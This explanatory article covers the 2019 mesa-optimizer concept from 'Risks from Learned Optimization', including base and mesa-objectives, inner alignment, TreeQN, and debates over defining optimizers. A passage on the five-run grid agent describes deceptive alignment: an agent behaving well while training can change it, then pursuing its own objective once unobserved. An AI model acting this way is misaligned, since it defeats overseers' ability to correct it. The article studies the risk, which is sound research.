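# The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer: internal search over an explicitly represented objective

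## Training, objectives and search

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine-learning model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that when it runs, it searches among possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Programmers choose the objective used to train a model but not the objective, if any, that the trained model uses, and the two may differ. The 2019 definition depends on how a model computes its outputs, so two models can behave alike while only one is a mesa-optimizer. Much of the later argument over the definition stems from this feature.

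### How training produces a model

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights are the strengths of the connections between neurons, and a large model has billions of them. In a network for recognizing images, the early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers may combine these into faces or objects. These features come out of training and, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, nobody codes them by hand.

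Training needs a number that measures how well the network is doing. This is often a loss, which is high when the network does badly. For a language model learning to predict text, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Gradient descent is the standard way to lower the loss. For each weight, the training program calculates how the loss would change if that weight went up a little, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the loss by 0.02, the slope is 2, and with a step size of 0.001 the program lowers the weight by 0.002. The program updates all the weights at once and repeats the procedure many times, each time on a fresh batch of examples.

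Reinforcement learning can be used for tasks that have no list of right answers to compare against. The model (here called an agent) acts in an environment and receives a reward, a single number that indicates only whether it is doing the task correctly. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) defines a policy as the function from states of the environment to actions, or to probabilities of actions. For example, a policy for a chess program assigns a move to every position. In the standard account given by *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the aim of training is a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

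Loss and reward play the same part, with the sign reversed, and one formula from Hubinger and colleagues covers both:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O(π_θ)]

Here θ stands for the weights, π_θ for the policy they produce, O for the training objective and E for the average over the training situations. Training looks for the weights θ* whose policy scores highest. (This is an idealization, since gradient descent moves from one setting of the weights to a nearby one and may never reach the best.) The weights affect the score only through the policy, so two settings that give the same actions in every training situation get the same score, however different the computations behind those actions. Programmers write the objective and the procedure for adjusting the weights, and the procedure determines everything else. It produces no description of the algorithm it finds, and the inner workings of current models,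 according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, "remain poorly understood".

### One maze, three programs

A small maze shows how much this leaves open. A robot stands at the entrance, where a corridor runs north to a junction. There it can turn left or right. The right-hand corridor leads east to a second junction, where the robot can go straight or turn left. Going straight leads to a third junction, where it can turn left or right, and the right-hand corridor leads to the exit. Every other corridor is a dead end, so the way out is right, straight, right.

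Three programs could drive the robot. The first is a memorized list, "right, straight, right", which the robot reads off one entry per junction. The second is a wall-follower, which keeps the robot's right side against a wall by taking the rightmost opening at every junction and turning back at dead ends. The third is a breadth-first search, which works on a map of the maze before the robot moves. It generates every route that involves one choice, "left" and "right", and scores each route 1 if it ends at the exit and 0 otherwise. Both score 0. It drops "left", which is a dead end, and extends "right" by one more choice, but "right, left" and "right, straight" also score 0. Of the two routes it generates next, "right, straight, left" scores 0 and "right, straight, right" scores 1, so the program sends the second route to the wheels.

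In all three runs, the robot takes the same corridors in the same order and collects the same reward, so a training process that scored only the robot's movements would give all three programs the same score.

If the exit is walled up and a new one opened at the end of the left-hand corridor from the first junction, the memorized list drives the robot to the old exit and leaves it facing a wall. The wall-follower takes the robot to the same spot, then back through two more dead ends before it gets out. Breadth-first search, given the new map, returns "left" within its first round. The wall-follower fails altogether if the finish is in a chamber in the middle of the maze whose walls don't connect to the outer wall, because the robot follows the outer wall all the way round and arrives back at the entrance. Breadth-first search still finds a route if there is one.

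The wall-following rule is a heuristic, a rule that gives a good answer without comparing alternatives. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, tic-tac-toe has simple rules for perfect play, so training doesn't need to produce a searching program for it. The wall-following rule is reliable in any maze whose start and finish lie on the same connected wall, but it cannot detect when that condition fails because it never checks a route against the finish.

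Machine-learning researchers would call the altered mazes off-distribution, meaning that they are unlike the situations seen in training. Most of the worry about learned objectives concerns this case. Evan Hubinger gave an example in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). Suppose that a model trains on small mazes that all have a green arrow at the end, and is then given larger mazes with the arrow at a random place in the middle. It may fail to solve the larger mazes, solve them and go to the end, or navigate with perfect competence to the arrow. The training mazes cannot distinguish the last two possibilities, because the arrow was always at the end. In the robot example, two breadth-first searches could be identical except for the line of code that determines which routes score 1.

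Hubinger argued that the obvious remedy, training on the situations in which the model will later work, can never achieve an exact match, if only because the date advances and the world changes. On this view, continued training during use helps less than one might expect, since the model must still act on each new case before it can be corrected. That seems right, though how much it matters depends on how serious a single mistake would be. Hubinger was concerned with errors that nobody can undo, unlike a robot's wrong turn, after which it can try again.

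If the three programs get the same training score, the inductive bias of the training process determines which one training finds. Inductive bias is the tendency to find some models rather than others that perform equally well on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues thought a bias toward simplicity was especially important, and they also used a maze to explain it. A list of turns gets longer as the maze does, but a general path-finding program stays the same length, so a training process that favored short descriptions might find a program that could solve every maze after training on only one. In the three-junction maze, the same bias would favor the list, which is about as short as a program can be. Searching takes computation each time the robot enters a maze, so Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that a penalty on running time would favor heuristics worked out in advance.

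The strength of these tendencies in real networks is an empirical question. Programmers can add an explicit penalty on complexity, and Hubinger and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks are biased toward simple functions even without one. But this bias is not enough to predict whether networks will learn search, because a function that is simple for a network to represent may not be short when written as a program.

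### Optimization power in bits

The 2019 paper also borrows a way of measuring how much optimizing has gone into a result. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, who set it out in the 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. Take all the possible outcomes and rank them by preference. Count those at least as good as the outcome that actually came about, and divide by the total. The result, p, is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. The optimization power is then

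log₂(1/p) bits.

Suppose a maze has ten junctions with two openings each, and only one of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of turns leads out. Coin flips would find that sequence with probability 1/1,024, so a program that picks it has exerted 10 bits of optimization power. Each further bit halves the probability of success by chance. Yudkowsky notes in the companion essay *Optimization* that 20 bits correspond to hitting a target of about one in a million.

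The figure depends on what counts as a random pick. A robot that bumped around blindly, instead of flipping a coin at each junction, would get out with a different probability, so the same success would equal a different number of bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, includes this baseline as a default probability distribution, which can be read as a belief about what happens if nobody acts. Readers of Yudkowsky's essays also objected that the measure ignores the number of attempts and the resources used, so trying every option in turn usually ranks as the best method. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this by proposing to divide optimization power by the resources used, and he reserved the word "intelligence" for efficient optimization.

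For the three programs, a more important limit is that the measure looks only at outcomes. In a ten-junction maze that all three can solve, the memorized list, the wall-follower and the breadth-first search each get 10 bits. But the work happened at different times. Whoever or whatever wrote the list had already picked out the right sequence, whereas the search does the picking when the robot enters the maze. Hubinger and colleagues built a small model on this difference. Let P be the total optimization power that training can apply, in bits, and N the number of different tasks the model will face. Giving the model the ability to do x bits of optimization for itself costs f(x) bits of training. Training spreads what remains over the N tasks, while the model can direct its own x bits at whichever task is in front of it. Each task therefore receives

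(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest.

As an invented example, suppose P is 1,000 bits, each maze needs 10 bits, and a search that contributes x = 10 bits per maze takes f(x) = 500 bits to produce. With 20 mazes, training that uses all of P for tuning gives each maze 50 bits, while training that also produces the search gives each one 25 + 10 = 35. Both are enough, but tuning alone gives more. With 200 mazes, tuning alone gives each maze only 5 bits, which is too few, while training with the search gives 12.5. The two approaches give equal totals at N = f(x)/x = 50 mazes, and above that the search gives more.

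Hubinger and colleagues offered this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. One assumption is that every task needs a completely distinct policy, but the wall-follower uses a single simple heuristic for a whole class of mazes. Variety in the tasks therefore favors search only to the extent that no such heuristic covers them. Their examples were chess, Go and shogi, for which the best programs of the time relied on a tree search that programmers had written by hand.

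### The 2019 paper and "optimization daemons"

Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant wrote the paper, with the first four contributing equally. Hubinger, under the username "evhub", began posting a version in installments, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), on the AI Alignment Forum on 31 May 2019. MIRI announced the paper in *New paper* (2019) on 7 June, and the paper itself is dated 11 June.

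The concern predates the term "mesa-optimizer". In *Mesa-Optimization*, a reference page on the same forum, Rice, Bensinger and Bloom trace a similar idea to a mailing-list message that Wei Dai wrote in December 2003. The usual name before 2019 was "optimization daemons", from a page of that title on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI safety. Rice and colleagues date the page to "probably" 2016. In it, Yudkowsky writes that heavy optimization pressure on a system can turn the system into an optimizer in its own right, which he calls a "daemon" of the process that produced it. The standard example was human beings. Natural selection favored brains whose goals correlated with reproduction, but those goals diverged from reproduction once people began to accumulate and share knowledge.

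Hubinger and colleagues kept evolution as an analogy, but in a footnote they say they hope to replace the "daemon" framework. They call it potentially misleading because the term grew out of discussions of humans and evolution and has anthropomorphic connotations. They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because a mesa-optimizer is one level below the training process, while a meta-optimizer is one level above it.

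## What the 2019 definition says, clause by clause

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for options that do well on an "objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". The options can be outputs, policies, plans, strategies or anything similar. Gradient descent is a base optimizer because it searches over possible models. If the model it finds is also an optimizer, that model is a mesa-optimizer.

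Hubinger and colleagues don't define "searching" or "explicitly represented" any further, so readers have to infer what these terms mean mostly from the cases they classify as optimizers or non-optimizers.

### A search inside the system

The word "internally" means that the system itself must run the search, rather than whoever or whatever produced it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer searched through possible tools for the job. Hubinger and colleagues also exclude plants, because plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. They count humans as optimizers because human brains run goal-directed optimization algorithms, though later critics have doubted this. They cite building computers as an example of the novel behavior that such algorithms make possible.

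The paper also separates a system's "purpose" (what it was optimized to do) from its "goal" (what it optimizes for). Every AI system has a purpose, since training or design shaped it for something. Whether it has a goal depends on the algorithm it is "physically implementing", not on its inputs and outputs. In the three-junction maze, the memorized list, the wall-follower and the breadth-first search produced identical turns, but only the breadth-first search is an optimizer.

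A more extreme case is a tabular model, which learns the correct output for each input separately. Hubinger and colleagues write that such a model will never be a mesa-optimizer. In principle, a table could list the move a chess engine would make in every possible position. It would play exactly as well as the engine, but only the engine would be an optimizer.

"Searching" includes both planning algorithms, which look through possible plans and pick those that do well, and gradient descent, which improves a single model step by step rather than choosing among several. Hubinger and colleagues call the second kind of optimizer a local optimization process and say it searches by hill-climbing. A mesa-optimizer could therefore compare many candidate plans or gradually improve one. They mention Universal Planning Networks as an example of the latter, since gradient descent runs as part of the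 network's own computation.

An optimizer must also have a space of options to search. The memorized list contains one route, and the wall-following rule yields one turn at each junction, so neither program has alternatives to choose between. Image classifiers are less clear. A typical classifier turns pixels into a label through a fixed series of multiplications and additions, and Hubinger and colleagues conclude that such networks are not "in general" optimizers. The qualification is needed because, as they say in a footnote, optimization could in principle occur in any sufficiently expressive learned system.

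The definition sets no minimum size for the search space. A program that compared two routes and took the better one would satisfy the wording, although its search could contribute at most one bit of optimization power. The definition classifies a system as either an optimizer or not, without relating that classification to how many bits of optimization power the system has.

### The objective and how the system represents it

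An objective function takes an option and returns a score. In one of the paper's examples, the function returns 1 if a robot reached a door and 0 otherwise. Nobody needs to have written the function down or approved of it. Restating the definition on AXRP in 2021, Hubinger said that once a model selects from a large space by some criterion, that criterion "has become an objective of sorts". On this reading, the objective is whatever scores the options in the search, and the model need not be able to report it.

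The definition requires the system to represent its objective explicitly, which excludes systems whose behavior happens to maximize something they contain no score for. In the breadth-first search, a programmer can point to the line of code that gives 1 to routes ending at the exit, and changing that line sends the robot somewhere else. A trained network has weights instead of such a line, and Hubinger and colleagues offer no test for when weights explicitly represent an objective.

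Other passages in "Risks from Learned Optimization" suggest that the requirement of an explicit representation is not very strict, and that the representation can be inexact or leave most of the detail to another part of the system. The paper discusses networks whose objective only approximates the base objective, because the network cannot represent the base objective perfectly. It also allows for an objective that "points to" information held elsewhere in the model instead of spelling that information out.

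In the glossary, Hubinger and colleagues write "internally-represented" where the main text has "explicitly represented", and the glossary's version is looser. If a network's criterion for choosing plans were spread across millions of weights, with no separable part, it would be internal, but many people would hesitate to call it explicit. Hubinger and colleagues don't remark on the difference and seem to treat the phrases as interchangeable.

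Hubinger and colleagues' evolution example doesn't fit well with the requirement that the objective be explicitly represented. They describe natural selection as a base optimizer whose objective is inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in spreading its genes, including through relatives. The code for gradient descent contains a loss function, but nothing in nature stores a fitness function and ranks organisms by it. Hubinger and colleagues present the comparison as a first approximation and don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny, so this is probably a weakness of the example more than of the definition.

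### TreeQN, a network that plans by tree search

The 2019 paper refers to TreeQN, a design for game-playing agents, to show what a neural network that is an optimizer might look like. *TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) starts from an established type of agent called a DQN. A DQN's network takes the current situation as input and estimates each available action's Q-value, which is the total reward to expect after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. In an ordinary DQN, the last layers of the network calculate the Q-values directly. TreeQN replaces those layers with a small planner.

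The planner's encoder first turns the image on the screen into a list of numbers that represents the current state. A transition function takes this list and one possible action and predicts the list for the next state, while another component predicts the reward for that step. The network repeats this from each predicted state until it has a tree of every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth. With four possible moves and a depth of three, the tree has 4³, or 64, complete sequences. A value function then estimates how good each predicted state is, and the network passes the estimates back down the tree to the actions available now.

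In the simplest version, the value of an action is

Q(z, a) = r(z, a) + γ max_a′ Q(z′, a′)

where z is the current state, a the action, r the predicted reward, z′ the predicted next state and a′ an action available there. The discount γ is a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. (At the end of the tree, the estimated value of the last state takes the place of the maximum.) Suppose that moving left brings a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards, while moving right brings nothing at first but leads to a state where the best move is worth 2. If γ is 0.9, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent goes right. The actual network uses a weighted average instead of the maximum, which lets training adjust every branch and not only the best one.

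TreeQN has a counterpart to each clause of the definition. The options are sequences of actions, the search consists of building and scoring a tree, and the predicted rewards and values supply the objective. All of this happens inside the network whenever the agent chooses a move. But Hubinger and colleagues call TreeQN an optimizer "by design" because its programmers built in the tree. They suggest that an ordinary DQN with a sufficiently expressive network might instead learn a similar algorithm.

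Given that suggestion, Hubinger and colleagues apparently don't count choosing the largest of a few ready-made scores as search. An ordinary DQN agent already chooses the highest number from a short list of Q-values, but they write that one trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search, "producing a mesa-optimizer".

TreeQN is a less clear example than the footnote implies. Farquhar and colleagues trained the whole network to produce accurate Q-values, and little in this training forced the predicted states to resemble real future states. They tried penalizing mismatches between the two but dropped the penalty because it didn't improve performance, though they kept a similar penalty on predicted rewards, which did. In the trained agents, the scores in the tree sometimes matched sensible reasoning about the game, but the agents often didn't go on to take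 the actions on the highest-scoring branches. Farquhar and colleagues point out that one can also view TreeQN as an agent without a planner, in which a repeating block of layers replaces the usual ones.

The tree appeared to help. In a box-pushing game, agents with trees of depth two and three learned faster and ended up performing better than agents with a tree of depth one, although depth made a less clear difference in Atari games. Establishing what the numbers in the tree represented is harder. Even when programmers have built the search by hand, they may not know whether the trained network is comparing plans or using the same components for something else.

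### Base, mesa- and behavioral objectives

The base objective is the criterion training uses to select a model, and the mesa-objective is the criterion a mesa-optimizer uses in its own search. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in the training mazes is red, so the robot might search for doors or for anything red. A maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors would show which of these it searches for.

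After training, the base objective plays no part in producing the robot's actions. The weights are fixed, and the search inside the model selects actions by whatever criterion they encode. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a mesa-optimizer in an unfamiliar situation to serve its mesa-objective more reliably than the base objective.

The behavioral objective is the objective that a system appears to pursue, judged from its behavior alone. Hubinger and colleagues define it more exactly as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, an idea they take from Jan Leike and colleagues. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of behavior and looks for a reward that the behavior would maximize.

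The glossary of "Risks from Learned Optimization" formally defines the behavioral objective as the one recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning. This is too imprecise to count as a formal definition, because the paper doesn't specify what would make the procedure perfect. Its review of related work also notes that behavior generally does not determine a unique reward function. In the training mazes, for example, "reach a door" and "reach something red" fit the robot's movements equally well. The same record of behavior can therefore support several behavioral objectives, and choosing between them requires a further assumption.

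Even a brick arguably has a behavioral objective, because one can always write a function that gives 1 to whatever a system does and 0 to everything else. A brick on a garden wall scores 1 by staying there, and if somebody knocks it off, it scores 1 by falling. The function is trivial because it fits any object, and because nobody can use it to predict what the brick will do next without already knowing. "Reach something red," by contrast, is short and gives a definite prediction for mazes the robot has never entered.

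Hubinger and colleagues argue that an optimizer is more likely to have a meaningful behavioral objective of this sort, since its search keeps selecting outputs for the same thing. They were right to say only "more likely", because a mesa-optimizer's behavior can suggest the wrong objective. In another of their examples, a cleaning robot's mesa-objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence, and its world model wrongly predicts that the dirt it cleans up will cease to exist. The robot cleans well throughout training, so an observer would conclude that its objective was clean floors, but it will stop cleaning if its world model improves.

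### Why training never inspects the mesa-objective

The formula for training in the previous section had one maximization. For a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues add another:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

O_base is the base objective, O_mesa is the mesa-objective, and the other symbols mean what they did before. The first half of the formula is the earlier formula for training, with the base objective as the scoring function. The second half describes the model, whose search finds the policy that scores best on the mesa-objective. The notation "π | θ" indicates that the mesa-objective depends on the weights, because it is part of what they encode.

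The mesa-objective does not appear in the first half. It can affect the training score only through the policy. Suppose two versions of the maze robot navigate perfectly, but one searches for doors and the other for red things. In 1,000 training mazes with red doors, both score 1 every time, so training does not favor either. If 50 of the mazes had blue doors and nothing red in them, the red-seeker would fail in those 50 and average 0.95 against the door-seeker's 1. Training would then favor the door-seeker based on the 50 failures rather than the rule that caused them.

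Gradient descent adjusts individual weights, including any that encode a mesa-objective. But if small changes to those weights don't change the model's action in any training situation, the gradient for them is zero and gradient descent leaves them as they are.

However, programmers often add a penalty on large weights, which is a kind of selection on the model's internals. Hubinger and colleagues describe such selection as usually "very coarse", and the penalty depends only on the size of the weights, not on what they compute. They considered selecting models by examining their internals more closely, but judged in 2019 that the available methods for understanding networks were not good enough.

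Richer training data does not necessarily solve the problem. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The base objective rewards only the light. A model that maximizes button presses and a model that maximizes light will both press the button as often as they can and earn the same reward. Training selects on behavior, so it does not favor either model, even though the environment contains the information needed to tell their objectives apart, since the reward arrives with the light and not with the press.

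A model could score well on the base objective because it is pursuing a different mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that makes five runs through a small grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, and the agent's mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many of the five runs as possible. Training can change the agent after each of the first two runs but not after that, and the example assumes that the agent's model of the world includes these facts. If the agent goes to B on the first run, training rewrites its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B three times, it reaches B three times. The second plan is better by the mesa-objective and also earns a perfect training score. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, which was still hypothetical in 2019.

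Both halves of the two-level formula are idealizations. The second assumes that the model finds the best possible policy for its mesa-objective, but the cleaning robot with the mistaken model of the world does not find it.

### Inner alignment

In the 2019 paper, inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended. If the programmers wanted the maze robot to leave the building but rewarded it for reaching any door, including cupboard doors, outer alignment would fail. If the robot then learned to look for red things instead of doors, inner alignment would fail too. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective across different situations, and pseudo-aligned if it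 agrees on past training data but not in every situation the model might meet.

Inner alignment in this sense presupposes a mesa-optimizer. A model that runs on heuristics has no mesa-objective to compare with the base objective, even if the model fails badly off-distribution. Hubinger and colleagues accept that if developers could reliably prevent mesa-optimizers from arising, they might not need to solve inner alignment.

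### The whole network, not an agent inside it

A mesa-optimizer is a whole neural network that runs an optimization process as its algorithm. The whole network counts as the optimizer because training selects the whole model, and the whole model produces the actions. Under the heading "Possible misunderstanding", Hubinger and colleagues reject the reading that a mesa-optimizer is a small agent that forms inside the network and pursues its own ends while the rest of the network gets on with the task. In TreeQN, the planner occupies only the later layers, after the encoder, but the optimizer is the complete agent. The same would hold for a network that had learned its planner in training.

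Hubinger and colleagues have in mind a base optimizer that is a simple procedure, such as gradient descent, rather than an agent that chooses to delegate. The procedure finds a search algorithm because that algorithm scores well. They add in a footnote that some of their arguments would still apply if the base optimizer were intelligent.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also distinguishes mesa-optimization from cases where optimizing is the assigned task. Researchers can train one system to tune the gradient descent that trains another, but the paper is about a different kind of learned optimizer. Mesa-optimization can arise on any task where search is useful, such as solving a maze.

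### The authors' reservations

Hubinger and colleagues did not regard the definition as final. They write that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, and that this and the difficulty of seeing inside neural networks would make it hard to judge whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer. They raise the same problem for formal verification, which uses algorithms to prove that a system has some property, because proving that a network is free of dangerous optimization requires a formal specification of optimization. Two years later, on the AXRP podcast, Hubinger still called optimization notoriously difficult to define.

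The paper contains no confirmed example of a mesa-optimizer in machine learning. Hubinger and colleagues expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and they describe their work as speculative. They thought the closest existing research was on networks trained to learn new tasks without further changes to their weights. Wang and colleagues had argued that one such network must be running its own learning procedure, because it could cope with extremely varied environments without retraining. This inference from behavior to internal structure may well be correct, but good performance alone cannot establish it under the 2019 definition.

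In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues also expressed a reservation about using search as the defining feature. They worried about a system that pushes the world toward "some coherent but unsafe objective", and assumed that a system that searches has enough structure for its objective to be coherent. They thought this assumption was reasonable, but wrote that it was "unclear both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient".

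If search is not necessary, the definition would not cover a system that steers consistently toward a harmful result without comparing options. The definition could also cover a system that pursues nothing in particular, if search is not sufficient. For example, a maze program could draw a new scoring rule at random before every run. It would search for the best route each time, but over many runs its robot would not tend to end up in any particular place.

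## Why the authors defined an optimizer by its internals

The 2019 definition is hard to apply because nobody can tell whether a system meets it without knowing how the system works. It would be easier to define an optimizer by its effects, or by how well one can predict it. The case against defining an optimizer by its effects rests largely on two examples that Daniel Filan published in 2018.

### Bottle caps and livers

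A definition by effect compares the actual world with one where the system is missing or acts randomly. If some quantity is much higher with the system than without it, the system counts as optimizing for that quantity. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power similarly compares the actual outcome with a random pick.

One of Filan's counterexamples was the bottle cap, an example that Hubinger and colleagues later used. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, came up with it in conversation. Without a cap, the water in a bottle would evaporate, or spill when somebody knocked the bottle over. The cap keeps the water in, so under a definition based on effects, the cap itself is an optimizer, as well as its designer.

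Filan himself didn't find the example fully convincing. Yudkowsky counts a thing as an optimizer only if that is the simplest way to describe it, and a cap is easier to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape. Filan therefore added an example that this condition doesn't exclude, his own liver, which is complicated and works in a way that is hard to describe. If it stopped working, Filan would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance is much higher with it than without it. And if the rest of his body stays as it is, the liver could do hardly anything to raise the balance much further. Judged by its effects, the liver is a nearly perfect maximizer of his bank balance.

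The usual account is that a liver breaks down toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion. Filan preferred it even though he thought it less precise about what the liver does. Evolution produced livers because they help organisms survive and reproduce, and a person has to be alive to earn money. That explains the connection between Filan's liver and his bank balance without assuming that the liver is trying to increase it.

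Filan concluded that a definition should refer to the algorithm a system runs. He counted gradient ascent (gradient descent with the sign reversed) as optimization because he could see that each step improves its objective a little. Ideally, programmers could tell whether code optimizes by reading it, without running it. He had a practical worry, much like the one in the 2019 paper, that a programmer might use reinforcement learning to select a controller and not realize that the controller was itself optimizing for something else.

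The 2019 definition excludes both examples, because a bottle cap has no options to compare and a liver contains nothing that scores bank balances. But it does not meet Filan's standard, since nobody can tell whether a network satisfies it simply by reading the network's weights. When Filan reviewed his examples after the paper appeared, he still knew of no definition that allowed such a check. Others have responded to him with definitions based on how reliably a system moves toward the same result from different starting points.

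### Predicting a system by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a stronger rival, and Hubinger gave it as an example of a behavioral definition on AXRP. Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. Physics is enough to predict how a stone will fall. For an alarm clock, it is easier to rely on the design, and someone who knows nothing about electronics can predict that a clock set for seven will ring at seven. The intentional stance treats a thing as having beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those goals given those beliefs. Somebody playing against a chess program can use it to predict that the program will take an undefended queen, without knowing any of its code. In Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and goals if this method reliably predicts its behavior, and there is no further fact about whether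 it really has them.

Under this approach, an optimizer is a system whose behavior people can predict well by assuming that it pursues some objective. Filan's examples pose little problem for this definition. Assuming that a bottle cap has a goal doesn't help anyone predict what it will do, and assuming that a liver's goal is money barely helps a doctor predict how it will process a dose of paracetamol.

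Filan had a separate objection to definitions that call a system an optimizer if people can't usefully predict it from its mechanism but can predict it from an objective. A person who has a program's source code can work out every output mechanically, and so doesn't need the objective. It would be strange if a program stopped being an optimizer when its author published the code. Dennett's reply to objections of this sort seems fair. He held that a being who could predict people from physics alone would still be missing a real pattern in their behavior.

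Hubinger had a separate reason from Filan's complaint for defining an optimizer by its internals. He told Filan that a behavioral definition was not necessarily wrong, but he could not use one to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer.

### What training scores leave open

Hubinger's argument on AXRP starts from models that behave alike in training, such as two maze-solving models, one that heads for a green arrow and one that heads for the end of the maze. A bundle of heuristics with no internal objective could also behave the same way in training. Hubinger called this problem "unidentifiability". In larger mazes with the arrow moved, the heuristics may fail, which Hubinger would describe as a lack of capability robustness. A model that competently reaches the arrow in these mazes is capability robust but not objective robust, and Hubinger was most concerned about this combination.

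Inductive biases determine which of these models training finds. To predict the result, a researcher needs to know how simple each model is, or how easily gradient descent can reach it, and both depend on the model's internals. For instance, a network might detect a patch of green with a handful of weights, whereas recognizing the end of a maze might take some representation of how the corridors connect. If so, a bias toward simplicity would favor the model that seeks the arrow. The description "behaves as if it wanted to reach the arrow" doesn't help with this comparison, because many mechanisms fit it, some simple and some not.

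Filan objected that gradient descent mostly selects on behavior, and that researchers know far more about a network's outputs than about its internals. It might therefore be easier to predict only that trained models will act as if they were optimizing the training objective, because acting that way scores best.

Hubinger agreed that training works like this and thought it was a problem in itself. In part of his research, he had looked for ways to reward networks for internal properties, such as being easier to understand. But Filan's prediction covers only behavior in training, where it holds equally for the model that seeks the exit, the one that seeks the arrow and the bundle of heuristics. Filan also asked whether behavior outside training would be covered by generalization bounds, theorems that limit how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training data. Hubinger replied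 that these theorems assume the new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, and that this assumption fails in practice.

Hubinger's reply shows that we can't tell from training behavior alone what a model will do later, but it doesn't show that optimizers should be defined by search. If the arrow-seeker and the exit-seeker both plan their routes by search, both are mesa-optimizers and differ only in their mesa-objectives, so the definition groups together the two models Hubinger most wanted to tell apart. A defender of behavioral definitions could add that the two do behave differently in mazes nobody has tried yet. To justify defining optimizers by search, Hubinger also needed reasons to think that training tends to produce models that search. On the podcast he said that search is a relatively simple procedure and that it generalizes well, and the 2019 paper develops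 both reasons.

### How varied tasks could favor search

The argument about generalization uses the small model in which training spends f(x) of its P bits on producing x bits of search and spreads the rest over N tasks. Hubinger and colleagues take P to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. In symbols, training settles on

x* = argmax_x [(P − f(x))/N + x], with f(x) no larger than P.

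To find the maximum, consider one extra bit of search. It adds one bit to every task but uses f′(x) bits of training, where f′ is the slope of f. Using those bits for tuning instead would add f′(x)/N bits to every task. The extra bit of search is therefore the better use as long as f′(x) is below N, and the best x is where f′(x) = N, if there are enough bits of training to reach it.

Suppose P is 10,000 bits and f(x) = x², so each further bit of search increases f(x) by more than the last. The slope of x² is 2x, and setting 2x = N gives x = N/2.

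| Tasks (N) | Best x | Cost of search, f(x) | Tuning per task | Total per task | Total with tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With 10 tasks, search supplies about half a percent of the bits each task receives. With 100 tasks it supplies 40 percent, and with 200 it supplies all of them, because producing the search uses the whole budget. Adding more tasks can't raise x any further, so each of a thousand tasks would still get 100 bits, while tuning alone would give them 10 bits each.

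Choosing f(x) = x² makes search look better than it should when there are few tasks. The first small amount of search takes almost no bits, so the model's optimum includes some search even for 10 tasks. Real search algorithms probably take more to get started, an issue Hubinger and colleagues discuss under the name "reachability". Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves the score at all. If any search required 500 bits in addition to the x², no search would be better for 10 tasks, and search would help only from about 45 tasks upward.

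The amount of training matters too. In this example, the best x doesn't depend on P until the budget runs out. If P were 1,000,000 bits, the best amount of search for 200 tasks would still be 100 bits, but each task would also get 4,950 bits of tuning. Search would then be a minor part of how the model worked. Developers have increased both the amount and the variety of training since 2019, so this example doesn't clearly predict which effect should be larger.

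A more important assumption is that f(x), what it takes to produce search, doesn't depend on the number of tasks. The paper's reason is that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same wherever one applies it. In the comments on the forum version by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, a reader called an early statement of this "blatantly false", arguing that efficient search relies on knowledge of the particular problem. Finding the longest path through a network, for example, is hard in general but easy if the links all run one way and never loop back. The reply was that f(x) does vary, but probably less than the amount of search that different tasks need, and the footnote now describes it as only "relatively independent" of the environment.

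The disagreement matters to the result. If f(x) rose in proportion to the number of tasks N, say f(x) = Nx²/100, the best x would be 50 bits whether there were 10, 100 or 200 tasks, and a greater variety of tasks would no longer favor more search.

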